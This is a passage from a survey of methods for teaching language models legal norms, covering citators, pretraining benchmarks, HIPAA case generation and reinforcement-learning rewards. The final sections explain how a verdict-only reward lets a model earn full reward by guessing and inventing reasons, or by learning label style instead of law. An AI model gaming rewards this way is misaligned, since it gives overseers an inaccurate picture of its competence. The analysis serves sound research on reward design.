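Lawyers get this information from a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and warns when one of them has overruled or criticised it. The best known are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. The publishers add these warnings themselves, so a developer may need a licence to train on them. Zhang and colleagues took their pairs from a free list in the Constitution Annotated, a US government publication, but the list includes only Supreme Court decisions that the Court later expressly overruled. Software could find more overruled decisions. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes a task of deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier case.

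A developer cannot assume that the newest decision is the law. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) defines overruling as a contrary decision by a court that has power to overrule the earlier one. If a trial judge ignores a binding precedent, the judge has made a mistake and the precedent remains binding. In the formal account in *When Precedents Clash* (2024), a precedent stops binding courts only in decisions made after its overruling, so a judge who followed it before then was applying the law correctly.

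Law can also lose its force in ways that a single "overruled" label would miss.

| What happened | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A court overruled part of a decision | *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled part of *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) | Which holding fell and which survived |
| A constitutional amendment reversed a decision | The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) reversed *Dred Scott* on citizenship | The amendment, since no later court decision did this |
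| A court made a law unenforceable | After *Loving*, Alabama's constitution still banned interracial marriage until 2000 | The date of the ruling and the date of removal |
| A legislature moved a rule to a new statute | China's Civil Code replaced its Contract Law in 2021 and kept many of its rules | The new article, because the norm is still in force |

*Booth* shows how easily people can get this wrong. It barred juries in death-penalty cases from hearing how a murder had affected the victim's family and from hearing what sentence the family wanted. *Payne* lifted only the first ban. Oklahoma's highest criminal court read *Payne* as lifting both, and the Supreme Court corrected that error in 2016.

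### Deleting, labelling or pairing

Deleting old law is easy, and it suits a tool that only answers questions about current rules. The LegalOne team did something similar for its Chinese model by keeping only recent legal documents. But deleting *Booth* would remove the ban that still applies, while leaving in the lower-court decisions that followed the ban that no longer does. A reader of *Payne* would also find a long argument against a decision missing from the corpus. Courts still need old law too, because they usually judge a contract signed in 2015 by the rules of 2015. Henderson and colleagues left their corpus unfiltered partly because they think legal models have to understand the unjust laws behind the civil-rights cases.

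Labelling keeps the documents and adds a note of their status. The label for *Booth* might read "US Supreme Court, 1987; ban on evidence of the family's suffering overruled in 1991; ban on the family's opinion of the sentence still in force". If the training program splits the judgment into pieces, every piece needs the label, or the model will train on most of the judgment without it. Decisions that relied on the overruled part need labels too. Someone also has to keep the labels up to date. A corpus finished in 2021 would have marked *Roe v. Wade* as valid, and the Supreme Court overruled it the following year.

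Pairing puts the old and new answers to the same question side by side, with the court's reason for the change:

| Question about a death-penalty trial | In 1988 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| May the jury hear how the murder affected the victim's family? | No | Yes, if the state allows it |
| May the family tell the jury what sentence it wants? | No | No |

The second question keeps the model from learning that a later answer always reverses an earlier one. Pairing decisions teaches the change most directly, but a lawyer has to find a question that both decisions actually answer. *Brown* and *Plessy* would be a poor pair, because *Brown* concerned schools and *Plessy* concerned trains. Having lawyers do this for a whole corpus is too expensive.

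None of these studies trained models on all three versions of a corpus, so the choice rests more on reasoning than on results. For a general model, labelling is probably the best default, with pairs for important norms that have changed, such as who may marry or which schools a child may attend. A developer could test this on a small scale by training one copy of a model on each version and asking each copy what the law requires now and what it required in 1950. The copy trained on the version with deletions might answer the first question well but would probably answer the second badly.

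## What pretraining on raw legal text teaches a model

Once a developer has chosen and labelled a legal corpus, continued pretraining is the easiest way to use it, because nobody has to write questions and answers first. Most published tests cannot show whether the model learns any norms this way, because they use legal language or compare models that differ in several ways at once.

### Vocabulary, patterns and norms

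A model that reads thousands of judgments about medical privacy could learn how lawyers write, which claims tend to succeed, or when a clinic may share a record. Each of these would show up in different results.

| What the model may have learned | Example | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal vocabulary and style | Judges write "the appeal is dismissed" | It predicts the words of unseen judgments better than before |
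| Patterns that predict outcomes | People without lawyers usually lose | It predicts the results of unseen judgments, but does much worse when the tester removes clues such as who had a lawyer |
| How to apply a norm | A clinic needs consent before telling an employer about a visit | It judges new events described in ordinary words, and changes its answer only when a relevant fact changes |

For the last test, a tester could write: "A manager rings a clinic and asks whether her assistant was in on Tuesday. The receptionist checks the screen and says yes." The model has to decide whether the receptionist should have answered. The model's answer should change if the caller is a doctor treating the assistant, but not if the visit was on Thursday.

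Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another. The Swiss models discussed earlier predicted the outcomes of appeals fairly well, but could do poorly in an area of law missing from their training data.

Pretraining favours vocabulary and style because of how the training program measures errors. It usually tries to reduce an average over all the words in the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)

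where N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a judgment has 8,000 words and the ruling depends on one of them, "unlawful". If the model raises the probability of that word from 50 to 90 per cent, the loss falls by less than 0.0001. It can gain far more by learning the judge's phrasing. The reasons also come before the ruling and usually give it away, so the model can predict "unlawful" from them without connecting it to what the receptionist did.

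### CaseHOLD and the first legal models

In 2021, a team that included Henderson released CaseHOLD, a test with more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions taken from American court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding in brackets, for example "(holding that a clinic may not confirm an appointment to an employer)". Each question gives the model the text around a citation, with the holding removed, and five holdings to choose from.

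The team compared versions of BERT trained on American court decisions with an ordinary BERT given extra training on general text, so that the amounts of training were comparable. The best legal version scored about seven points higher on CaseHOLD. Its advantage was much smaller at recognising sentences that overrule an earlier case, which the ordinary BERT already did almost perfectly. The team concluded that legal pretraining helps most when a task is difficult and its text resembles the pretraining corpus.

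That would be expected if the models had mainly learned legal language. A story about a receptionist told in everyday words looks much less like a judgment, so the advantage might shrink or disappear. CaseHOLD also doesn't require a model to decide whether somebody's conduct was allowed. The model can often find the right holding by matching the subject and phrasing of the surrounding text.

Henderson and colleagues used a version of CaseHOLD to test the model they had trained on *Pile of Law*.

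| Model | F1 on CaseHOLD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-large | 71.3 |
| BERT-large trained on *Pile of Law* | 75.0 |
| Smaller BERT trained on case law, as first reported | 75.4 |
| The same smaller model, tuned by the *Pile of Law* team | 78.5 |

The *Pile of Law* model beat the ordinary model of the same size by 3.7 points. But tuning raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points without additional legal text, so it is hard to attribute a modest gain to the corpus unless every model is tuned equally carefully. The smaller model's win also suggests that contracts, hearings and agency reports help little on a test made entirely from court opinions.

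*Pile of Law* reports that it was surprisingly hard to train a model on such varied documents. It suggests that a pretraining method that teaches a model to reason by analogy should help it across fields such as criminal and contract law. The corpus is varied enough to test this, but the paper leaves the test to others.

### Continued pretraining in Taiwan

The early BERT models could not hold a conversation or write an essay. For *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable model on Taiwanese law. They started from TAIDE, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been trained on an additional 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

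Llawa is a language model built by continuing an existing model's pretraining on 56 billion tokens of Taiwanese statutes and court documents and 41 billion tokens of German-language legal text, which was included because German law influenced Taiwan's. The training data also had 10 billion tokens of other material, including Buddhist scriptures, whose Classical Chinese resembles the language of Taiwanese law. Llawa was then fine-tuned on general instructions and legal tasks. For comparison, two other models were fine-tuned on the legal tasks alone, using a method that needs less compute and trains a small set of added parameters.

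One test had 662 multiple-choice questions from the bar and judicial exams, and another had 242 from a law journal. In a third, the model had to give the conclusion judges reached on a disputed legal point at a High Court symposium. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Extra training | Exam | Journal | Symposium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE | None | 24.9 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| Llawa | Legal text, then general and legal tasks | 28.6 | 33.5 | 53.1 |
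| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 38.8 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Legal tasks only | 36.6 | 32.6 | 52.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | None | 27.2 | 31.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | Legal tasks only | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 |

TAIDE did no better than guessing on the four-option exam questions. Llawa answered about 24 more correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it did not improve on the journal questions. That is little improvement for more than 100 billion tokens of training, especially since Mistral Nemo gained over ten points on the exam without continued pretraining on law.

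Even so, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the legal text. Llawa differs from TAIDE in both its legal pretraining and its fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune TAIDE on the same tasks without the legal text. The fine-tuning could have hidden a benefit from the legal text or produced the small gain by itself. It lowered the Llama model's exam score and raised Mistral's, so its effect on TAIDE is hard to predict.

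Later training also had large effects. When the team trained Llawa further to prefer the correct answers over its own, its symposium score fell from 53.1 per cent to 45.7 with one method and 43.9 with another. A developer who saw only the final model might wrongly blame the legal corpus for the lower score.

Chen and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining can improve some legal reasoning while weakening a model's ability to follow prompts. Earlier research they cite found this trade-off, but their own scores are inconclusive. Hou and colleagues describe a related risk, that a model trained only on legal text may lose general abilities, which is why many developers mix in ordinary text.

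The team's hardest test was a set of 40 essay questions on criminal law, each about an invented set of facts. Of their tests, it comes closest to applying a norm, but they did not report a score for Llawa. After fine-tuning on legal tasks, Mistral Nemo's score fell from 74.3 to 62.0 and Llama's from 68.3 to 51.4, as graded by GPT-4o. Training on short answers may have taught both models to leave out explanations.

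### Specialised models against general ones

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares finished models on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases, and the results seem at first to count against legal training. A model has to name the relevant statutes, identify the disputed issues and predict outcomes such as the criminal charge, the fine or the payment one side owes. The highest possible score is 1.

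| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| WisdomInterrogatory | Legal | 0.37 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | Legal | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 0.64 |

The two legal models did far worse than Gemini, but they started from much weaker models. Hou and colleagues report that WisdomInterrogatory came out in August 2023 and that its developers built it on Baichuan-7B, a Chinese model from the same year. They also list a 13-billion-parameter DISC-LawLLM from September 2023, again built on a Baichuan model. Gemini is a far newer system from a much larger company.

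The general models in the table show how much the starting model matters. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have eight billion parameters, and neither had received the team's legal training, yet their scores differ by 0.30, as much as those of DISC-LawLLM and Gemini. Measuring what legal training did for WisdomInterrogatory would require comparing it with Baichuan-7B on the same questions. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that legal training may not be enough when the underlying model is weak at reasoning and following instructions.

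A model's ranking also depends on the benchmark. In results that Hou and colleagues collected, WisdomInterrogatory came third of seven legal models on LawBench, another Chinese benchmark, but last on two others.

Hu and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 before and after they trained them. Llama's average score rose from 0.34 to 0.65 and Qwen's from 0.64 to 0.78, slightly above Gemini's. This is good evidence that legal training can help a model with legal tasks, but the training did not use raw text. The Chinese part consisted of 2.73 million questions and answers taken from judicial documents, with reasoning generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning followed.

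Their training method also shows how long texts can drown out a short answer. Because the reasoning was much longer than the answer, ordinary fine-tuning paid most attention to the reasoning. The team gave each part its own average:

loss = λ × (average error on the reasoning) + (1 − λ) × (average error on the answer)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Before any reinforcement learning, this raised Qwen's score from 0.74 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.77. Raw judgments have the same imbalance in a worse form, since nothing marks where the answer is.

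Qwen improved mostly at naming the right statute, where its score rose from 0.32 to 0.69. Its score for predicting the criminal charge barely moved, from 0.96 to 0.97. Apparently the model could already connect a description of a theft with the charge of theft, and needed training mainly to cite the relevant article of law. Knowing the article is useful to a lawyer, but a developer who wants to teach norms cares more about the judgment the model could already make.

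Some LawBench scores also suggest that a model can predict outcomes without knowing the rules behind them. WisdomInterrogatory scored 0.80 for predicting prison sentences, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.33 for finding the right statute, where Claude scored 0.82. It may have learned typical sentences for common crimes. The scoring for prison sentences also seems generous, because the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71 on that task despite scoring only 0.06 for statutes.

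### Shared components for moral and other judgments

If a model uses the same internal components to judge what is lawful and what is right, training it on legal decisions might also change its moral judgments. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied whether moral judgments share components with other kinds of judgment. They used 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

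The team wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They followed each phrase with "is morally" or just "is", and measured how much more probability the model gave to words such as "acceptable" than to words such as "wrong". Five people rated the pairs without knowing what the team expected. The final set had 80 moral pairs, 107 about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 that were purely descriptive.

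The main experiment concerned attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. For each head, the team ran the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better one, then recorded how far the answer moved. They expressed this effect as a share:

shareₕ = |eₕ| / Σ|e|

where eₕ is the effect of one head and the sum covers all the heads in the model. They had already used a separate set of moral phrases to pick ten important heads in each model. If those heads specialised in morality, their combined share should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. But averaged over the models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. When the team disabled the heads, the typical model lost 23 per cent of its preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other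 norms.

None of these was a legal norm. Some of the moral pairs involved property or consent, which the law also covers, but the raters did not say whether any of the conduct was unlawful. Since the same heads are used for four other kinds of norm, they probably help with legal verdicts too, but this is a guess.

Even if they do, that would not show that a model can learn morals from law. The same heads are involved when nobody has followed or broken a norm. Without the word "morally", their share was as large for winning or losing a village raffle as for manners or prudence. They probably help the model express that something is good or bad for a person, and a model can use them to condemn a crime without having learned the rule from a statute.

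Sharing components could also be a disadvantage. Legal training that makes a model more likely to call a late tax return unacceptable might also lead it to treat lateness as immoral. However, the models can tell the standards apart. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the raters chose in 81 to 92 per cent of cases.

Researchers who look inside a model for legal norms could mistake a response to particular words for a norm. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into many separate "features", and found features that were much more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. They then swapped the prompts' last words. In one small model, the features' average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally", and on neutral prompts it rose from 0.001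 to 0.096 when "morally" was the last word. This suggests that the features were mostly detecting the word "morally", and a feature that is active on privacy judgments might likewise be detecting "plaintiff" or "unlawful".

A researcher could extend the study with pairs in which only the law changes, such as parking for 50 or 70 minutes in a one-hour space, and with pairs in which law and morals conflict. But finding shared heads in a finished model would not show how training on law affects its moral judgments. To learn that, the researcher has to test the model before and after that training.

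### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would train three copies of one open model on equal amounts of text, say 10 billion tokens each, and use the original model as a baseline.

1. **Real judgments.** One copy reads court decisions. The researchers leave statutes out, because a statute would state the true rule even in a corpus with false outcomes.

2. **Non-legal text.** Another copy reads newspaper reports, biographies and similar writing about how people treat each other, without any court reporting. If it read physics papers instead, the legal copy might do better only because it had read more about human quarrels.

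3. **Judgments with shuffled outcomes.** The last copy reads the same decisions, but the researchers exchange the outcomes at random between cases of the same type. The vocabulary and the share of each outcome stay the same, while the connection between facts and outcome disappears.

For the shuffling, an "outcome" has to mean whether the conduct was allowed, not who won. Changing only the last line would leave the judge's reasons supporting the original outcome, so a language model would have to rewrite the reasons to match. It should also rewrite the real judgments without changing their outcomes, so that the training text is equally artificial for both legal copies. The researchers should not reverse every outcome, because the model could then learn a consistent rule that is the opposite of the law.

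The researchers should then briefly fine-tune all the copies in the same way to answer questions, using no legal or moral content. They would test the copies on about 1,000 new scenarios, written in ordinary words and kept offline so that no model has read them. Each scenario would have a counterpart that differs in one relevant fact. As with the straying cattle, the researchers should ask separately what the law allows and what most people would think of the conduct.

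These invented percentages of correct answers show how to read the results:

| Copy | No transfer | Legal text helps, but its outcomes do not | The model learns from the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained original | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Non-legal text | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Shuffled judgments | 71 | 77 | 71 |
| Real judgments | 71 | 77 | 77 |

Only the last column would support the claim that court decisions teach norms. In the middle column, the model might have learned from judgments which facts to notice, such as who is asking and whether anyone consented, but not what follows from them. With 1,000 scenarios and scores near 70 per cent, a gap of one or two points could be chance, but a gap of six probably would not be. The researchers should still repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same text can give different scores.

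The 2021 comparison behind CaseHOLD comes closest in its training design, because it compared training on legal text with training on extra general text. But it used a small early model and tested it on court opinions. The Taiwanese study used a more capable model but had no general-text control. Hu and colleagues compared each model with the same model before training, but they trained on worked answers and tested on court cases. GoldCoin, a project on American health-privacy law, included a baseline trained only on the text of the rules, which helps separate the effect of statutes from that of cases. None of these studies shuffled the outcomes.

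Most of the human work would go into writing the scenarios, because lawyers would have to agree on each answer and then remove every word that sounds like law. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Chen and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter model on about 107 billion tokens in roughly eight days with 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, training three copies on 10 billion tokens each would take a little over two days, and doing this three times would take about a week. Rewriting the judgments would take more computing, and people would have to check a sample of the results.

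## Training on cases built from legal rules

A developer can take a legal rule, write short cases that follow or break it, and train a model to decide them, instead of relying on it to pick up the norm from whole judgments. Researchers have done this mainly with privacy law, where the theory of contextual integrity gives them a fixed list of facts to put in every case.

### Contextual integrity as a formula

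The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004. It describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about (the subject), the type of information and the terms on which it moves. People's roles matter more than their names. Mr Smith may be a doctor at work, a customer in a supermarket and a father at home, and different norms govern what he may pass on in each role.

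In the example of the clinic's receptionist, changing the recipient and the terms reverses the verdict:

| Part of the flow | Call from the employer | Call from another doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic's receptionist | The clinic's receptionist |
| Recipient | The patient's employer | A doctor treating the patient |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | That she came in on Tuesday | That she came in on Tuesday |
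| Terms | No consent | For her treatment |
| Verdict | Forbidden | Permitted |

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GOLDCOIN*, write each legal norm as a condition on these parts:

(sender has role A) ∧ (recipient has role B) ∧ (subject has role C) ∧ (information is of type T) ∧ Ω → permit or forbid

The sign ∧ means "and", and Ω stands for the terms. The team uses four kinds of term: the purpose of the message, whether it answers an earlier one, who consented to it, and what the sender believes (for instance, that there is a medical emergency).

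A law contains many such norms, and one may permit a disclosure that another forbids. When the team labelled real cases, it treated a disclosure as lawful only if at least one norm permitted it and none forbade it. Requiring a norm that permits the disclosure suits HIPAA, which bars hospitals and insurers from disclosing health information unless one of its rules allows it. This requirement would work poorly for everyday conversation, where people may repeat most things that nobody has asked them to keep quiet.

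### Turning one rule into a training case

Few court cases about HIPAA are publicly available, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 write cases from the rules, a method they call GoldCoin. One of these rules, section 164.502(a)(1)(ii), lets a "covered entity", such as a hospital or health insurer, use or disclose health information for treatment, payment or health-care operations.

A program first arranges the privacy rules as a tree, with the whole law at the root and the most specific provisions as the leaves. The leaf for this rule is only a phrase about treatment, payment and operations, which means little by itself, so the program joins the text of every level on the path from root to leaf.

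| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| HIPAA | The name of the law |
| Part 164 | Security and privacy |
| Subpart E | Privacy of health information that identifies a person |
| 164.502 | General rules on using and disclosing it |
| 164.502(a) | No use or disclosure unless the rules permit or require it |
| 164.502(a)(1) | What a covered entity may do |
| 164.502(a)(1)(ii) | Use or disclose it for treatment, payment or health-care operations |

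GPT-4 then classified 269 of the 691 paths, including this one, as permitting a disclosure and 40 as forbidding one. The others only define terms, set requirements or state exceptions, and the team did not turn them into cases.

Next, GPT-4 wrote several stories of 200 to 500 words for each rule. Every story had to include the sender, recipient and subject, their roles, and the type of information. For 164.502(a)(1)(ii), a suitable story would be about a doctor who sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor so that they can plan her treatment.

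GPT-4 was prompted to work these facts into the story without listing them, but it did not always do so. One published story, about a nurse who reports her hospital for failing to sterilise surgical instruments, ends by identifying the "Sender" and the "Sender Role". A model trained on this story gets help from labels that real cases do not have.

A program then discarded any story that lacked a required fact. GPT-4 also had to name the rule its story illustrated and say whether that rule permitted the disclosure, and the program discarded the story if either answer didn't match the original rule. For example, if a story meant to illustrate 164.502(a)(1)(ii) was instead about a doctor reporting an infectious disease to a health department, GPT-4 should name a different rule, and the program would discard the story.

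The last step was meant to keep the collection varied. The team compared the stories using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and kept one per rule. According to the paper, it kept the one with the highest score. That would favour the stories most like the others, so either the paper describes the choice backwards or the step did the opposite of what the team intended.

This left 309 stories, which cost about $100 to generate. Two experts reviewed them and found the verdict correct in 99 per cent. GPT-4 had misclassified three of the rules.

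Each story became the input of a training example. The answer has three parts:

| Part of the answer | For the doctor's story |
|---|---|
| Facts of the flow | Sender: a doctor. Recipient: another doctor. Subject: a patient. Type: blood test results. Purpose: planning treatment |
| Rule | 164.502(a)(1)(ii), followed by its text |
| Verdict | Permit |

### Results on real American cases

Fan and colleagues tested four open models on disclosures described in real American court cases, after removing the courts' analysis. For comparison, they trained some copies of the models to recite each HIPAA rule when given its number, and others to answer cases with only "permit" or "forbid". The scores are macro-F1.

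| Model | Untrained | Trained on statute text | Trained on verdicts alone | GoldCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 40.8 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 47.1 | 41.7 | 53.7 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 43.2 | 51.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 56.7 | 59.8 | 62.4 | 64.8 |

Training on statute text lowered the score of every model except Llama2-13B, while GoldCoin raised the scores of all four. The best GoldCoin model came close to GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, which scored 67.7 when asked to follow the same steps.

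The models still made many mistakes. Most of the test cases were lawful disclosures, so a program that always answered "permit" would be right 81 per cent of the time, more often than any GoldCoin model. But that program's macro-F1 would be only about 45, because it would never find a violation.

The published scores also make it possible to work out how many disclosures of each kind the models judged correctly:

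| Model | Lawful disclosures recognised, of 87: before and after GoldCoin | Violations recognised, of 20: before and after GoldCoin |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42, then 64 | 8, then 10 |
| Llama2-7B | 52, then 80 | 8, then 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36, then 68 | 18, then 13 |
| Llama2-13B | 59, then 72 | 11, then 10 |

The gains came mainly from lawful disclosures that the untrained models had wrongly judged to be violations. Three of the four models found fewer violations after training, although a change of one or two cases could be chance. The training data had more stories about permitted disclosures than forbidden ones, which might have made the models more lenient. The team generated more stories about forbidden disclosures to match the 269 permitted ones and retrained two of the models, but their scores changed by less than two points. The extra stories all came from the same 40 rules, so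 they may have added little new information.

Llama2-13B named the right rule in only 57 of the 107 cases but gave the right verdict in 82, so in at least 25 cases it reached the right verdict under the wrong rule. Listing the facts first helped. Without that step, the model named the right rule in 47 cases and its macro-F1 fell to 59.7.

The filters also helped. When the team picked stories at random instead, Llama2-13B scored 60.1, barely more than it had after reciting the statute.

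In a separate task, the models had to decide whether HIPAA applied to a case, and Llama2-13B's score rose from 91.1 to 99.5. Such a high score may partly reflect differences in writing style, which a model could learn to recognize without knowing what HIPAA covers. In training, the HIPAA cases were stories written by GPT-4, and the others came from real court decisions. In the published examples, the unrelated case is full of citations and filing dates, while the HIPAA cases read like short stories, including a real one that GPT-4 had rewritten.

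### Why examples may teach more than recited rules

One of the real cases concerned an 88-year-old woman whom a county agency suspected was a victim of financial abuse. She agreed to release her medical information, then withdrew her consent. The agency's investigator still told a court about her confusion and memory loss, and this disclosure counts as permitted under HIPAA. To reach that conclusion, a model has to recognise that the investigator is the kind of person the rule describes and that the disclosure can be permitted even though the woman withdrew her consent.

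The statute contains the legal terms but not the people and situations they apply to. A model trained to recite it learns which words follow a section number. A story presents the facts with the rule and the verdict, so the model can practise connecting them. Fan and colleagues offer the same explanation, saying that training directly on abstract legal concepts confused the models. After training to recite the rules, Llama2-7B recognised only 31 of the 87 lawful disclosures. Perhaps repeated training on the phrase that a covered entity "may not use or disclose" health information led it to predict prohibitions.

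But the comparison somewhat favoured GoldCoin. The models that recited the rules never practised giving a verdict, so some of GoldCoin's advantage may come from practice at the task. GPT-4 also added its own understanding of each rule when it turned an abstract phrase into a believable event. A better control would train one copy of the model on GPT-4's plain-language explanations of the same rules, and give every copy the same practice at answering "permit" or "forbid" on an unrelated subject. If the copy trained on stories still did better, the examples themselves would probably be the reason.

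### Rewarding correct verdicts

GoldCoin fine-tunes a model to reproduce one particular answer word for word, so a sound explanation in different words counts as an error. The developer also has to obtain a written explanation for every case. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because the model writes its own reasoning and a program checks only the verdict.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used this method with HIPAA and two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The model reads a case and decides whether the law permits the conduct, prohibits it or does not apply. The reward is

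R = 1 if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

The training program then raises the probability of answers that received a higher reward than expected. It also limits the size of each change, so a few lucky guesses do not alter the model too much.

The thousands of cases about the AI Act can hardly be court decisions, although the team describes its cases as real. The Act's first bans took effect only in February 2025.

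The team trained the model to imitate worked answers before using reinforcement learning, because a model that rarely answers correctly earns few rewards to learn from. It started with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that another group had trained on 114,000 worked problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote out its reasoning on about 5,000 legal cases, and a program checked the results. OpenThinker learned to imitate these answers, which also listed the sender, recipient and other parts of each flow. The team then applied the reward on the same cases. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts at each stage.

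| Stage | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 |
| After general reasoning training (OpenThinker-7B) | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 |
| After fine-tuning on legal reasoning | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 |

The team reports an improvement of 17.64 points over Qwen. The other group's general training contributed 9.06 points, imitating DeepSeek-R1 contributed 7.65, and reinforcement learning added only 0.93. About 0.78 of that 0.93 comes from one extra correct HIPAA verdict, because the HIPAA test was very small and the average counts the three laws equally.

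Results from six other models, all from the Qwen family, are no more encouraging. After the same fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the average by almost four points in two of them, lowered it in three and barely changed it in the sixth.

Reinforcement learning may have helped the model understand the facts of a case. Hu and colleagues tested this separately from verdicts, with multiple-choice questions such as who the sender was. The fine-tuned model got 71.8 per cent right, and 75.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, although it was never rewarded for getting these facts right. It may have had to read the cases more carefully to earn its reward. But the original Qwen had scored 72.2 per cent before general reasoning training reduced its score to 60.7, so much of the later gain was recovery.

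### Compliance Reasoner's three payoffs

In the follow-up *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Compliance Reasoner on invented cases about AI systems. They arranged the GDPR and the AI Act as trees, as the GoldCoin team had done with HIPAA. For each path, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one permitted case and one prohibited case, working through the parties, the facts, the legal issues and both sides' arguments. This pairing avoids GoldCoin's surplus of permitted stories and gives the model contrasting examples for every rule.

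After fine-tuning on DeepSeek's reasoning, the team used this reward:

R = F × (V + α)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if it does not. V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The team set the constant α to 1/9, which gives three possible payoffs:

| Answer | F | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, whatever the verdict | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Right format, wrong verdict | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
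| Right format, right verdict | 1 | 1 | 10/9 |

The formula multiplies by F, so a correct verdict gets no reward if the program cannot read it. The constant gives a readable answer a small reward even when the verdict is wrong, so the model can learn the format before it learns the law. A readable answer with the right verdict gets ten times that reward.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each case five times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers are fully correct, two are readable but wrong, and one is unreadable because its format is wrong. The average reward is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.51, so the correct answers score about +1.22, the wrong ones −0.74 and the unreadable one −0.96. Training makes the correct answers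 more likely and the others less likely.

If all five answers get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that case. This happens more often as a model improves, which may be one reason reinforcement learning adds little after good fine-tuning.

Compliance Reasoner started from Qwen3-8B, which judged 56.4 per cent of the AI Act cases correctly. Fine-tuning raised this to 63.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 66.9. On the GDPR cases, accuracy rose from 65.4 per cent to 75.7 with fine-tuning and then to 77.3 with reinforcement learning. Context Reasoner was also trained on these two laws, but it did about as well as the original Qwen3-8B on the AI Act cases and slightly worse on the GDPR ones.

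The verdicts that the reward treats as correct may also be unreliable. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge cases it had written, it agreed with the recorded verdict in only 59 per cent of the AI Act cases and 64 per cent of the GDPR cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Either the cases are very hard or many of the labels are debatable. Three doctoral students gave samples of the cases high marks for matching the law, but such marks are weaker evidence than a lawyer's own decision made without seeing the label. If the labels are unreliable, a model can earn rewards by learning how DeepSeek tends to write a "prohibited" story rather than what the law prohibits.

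### What a verdict-only reward misses

A model could answer that the clinic's receptionist acted unlawfully because HIPAA forbids selling patients' records. That verdict is correct, but the reason is wrong because nobody sold anything. If the reward depended only on the verdict, this answer would receive the full reward, and training would make that kind of reasoning more likely. When there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses and then makes up a reason will get the full reward about half the time.

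Hu and colleagues, the team from Zhejiang University and Alibaba whose fine-tuning method was described earlier, tried to reward more than the result. Their main rewards measure performance on the task itself, such as naming the right statute or predicting the charge. They add six auxiliary rewards:

| What the auxiliary reward checks | How | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer are in separate, marked sections | Program | 0 or 1 |
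| The answer contains every required field in a readable form | Program | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Citations of statutes follow the standard format | Program | 0 or 1 |
| The language is formal and neutral | Gemini 3 Pro | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| The cited statutes exist and the quoted text is accurate | Comparison with a database | Share of citations that pass |
| The cited statutes support the conclusion | Gemini 3 Pro | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

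Only the last check would clearly catch the mistake about selling records. The rule against selling them exists, so a model could cite it accurately and pass the check for authentic statutes. That check would instead catch a model that gets the verdict right but invents a statute.

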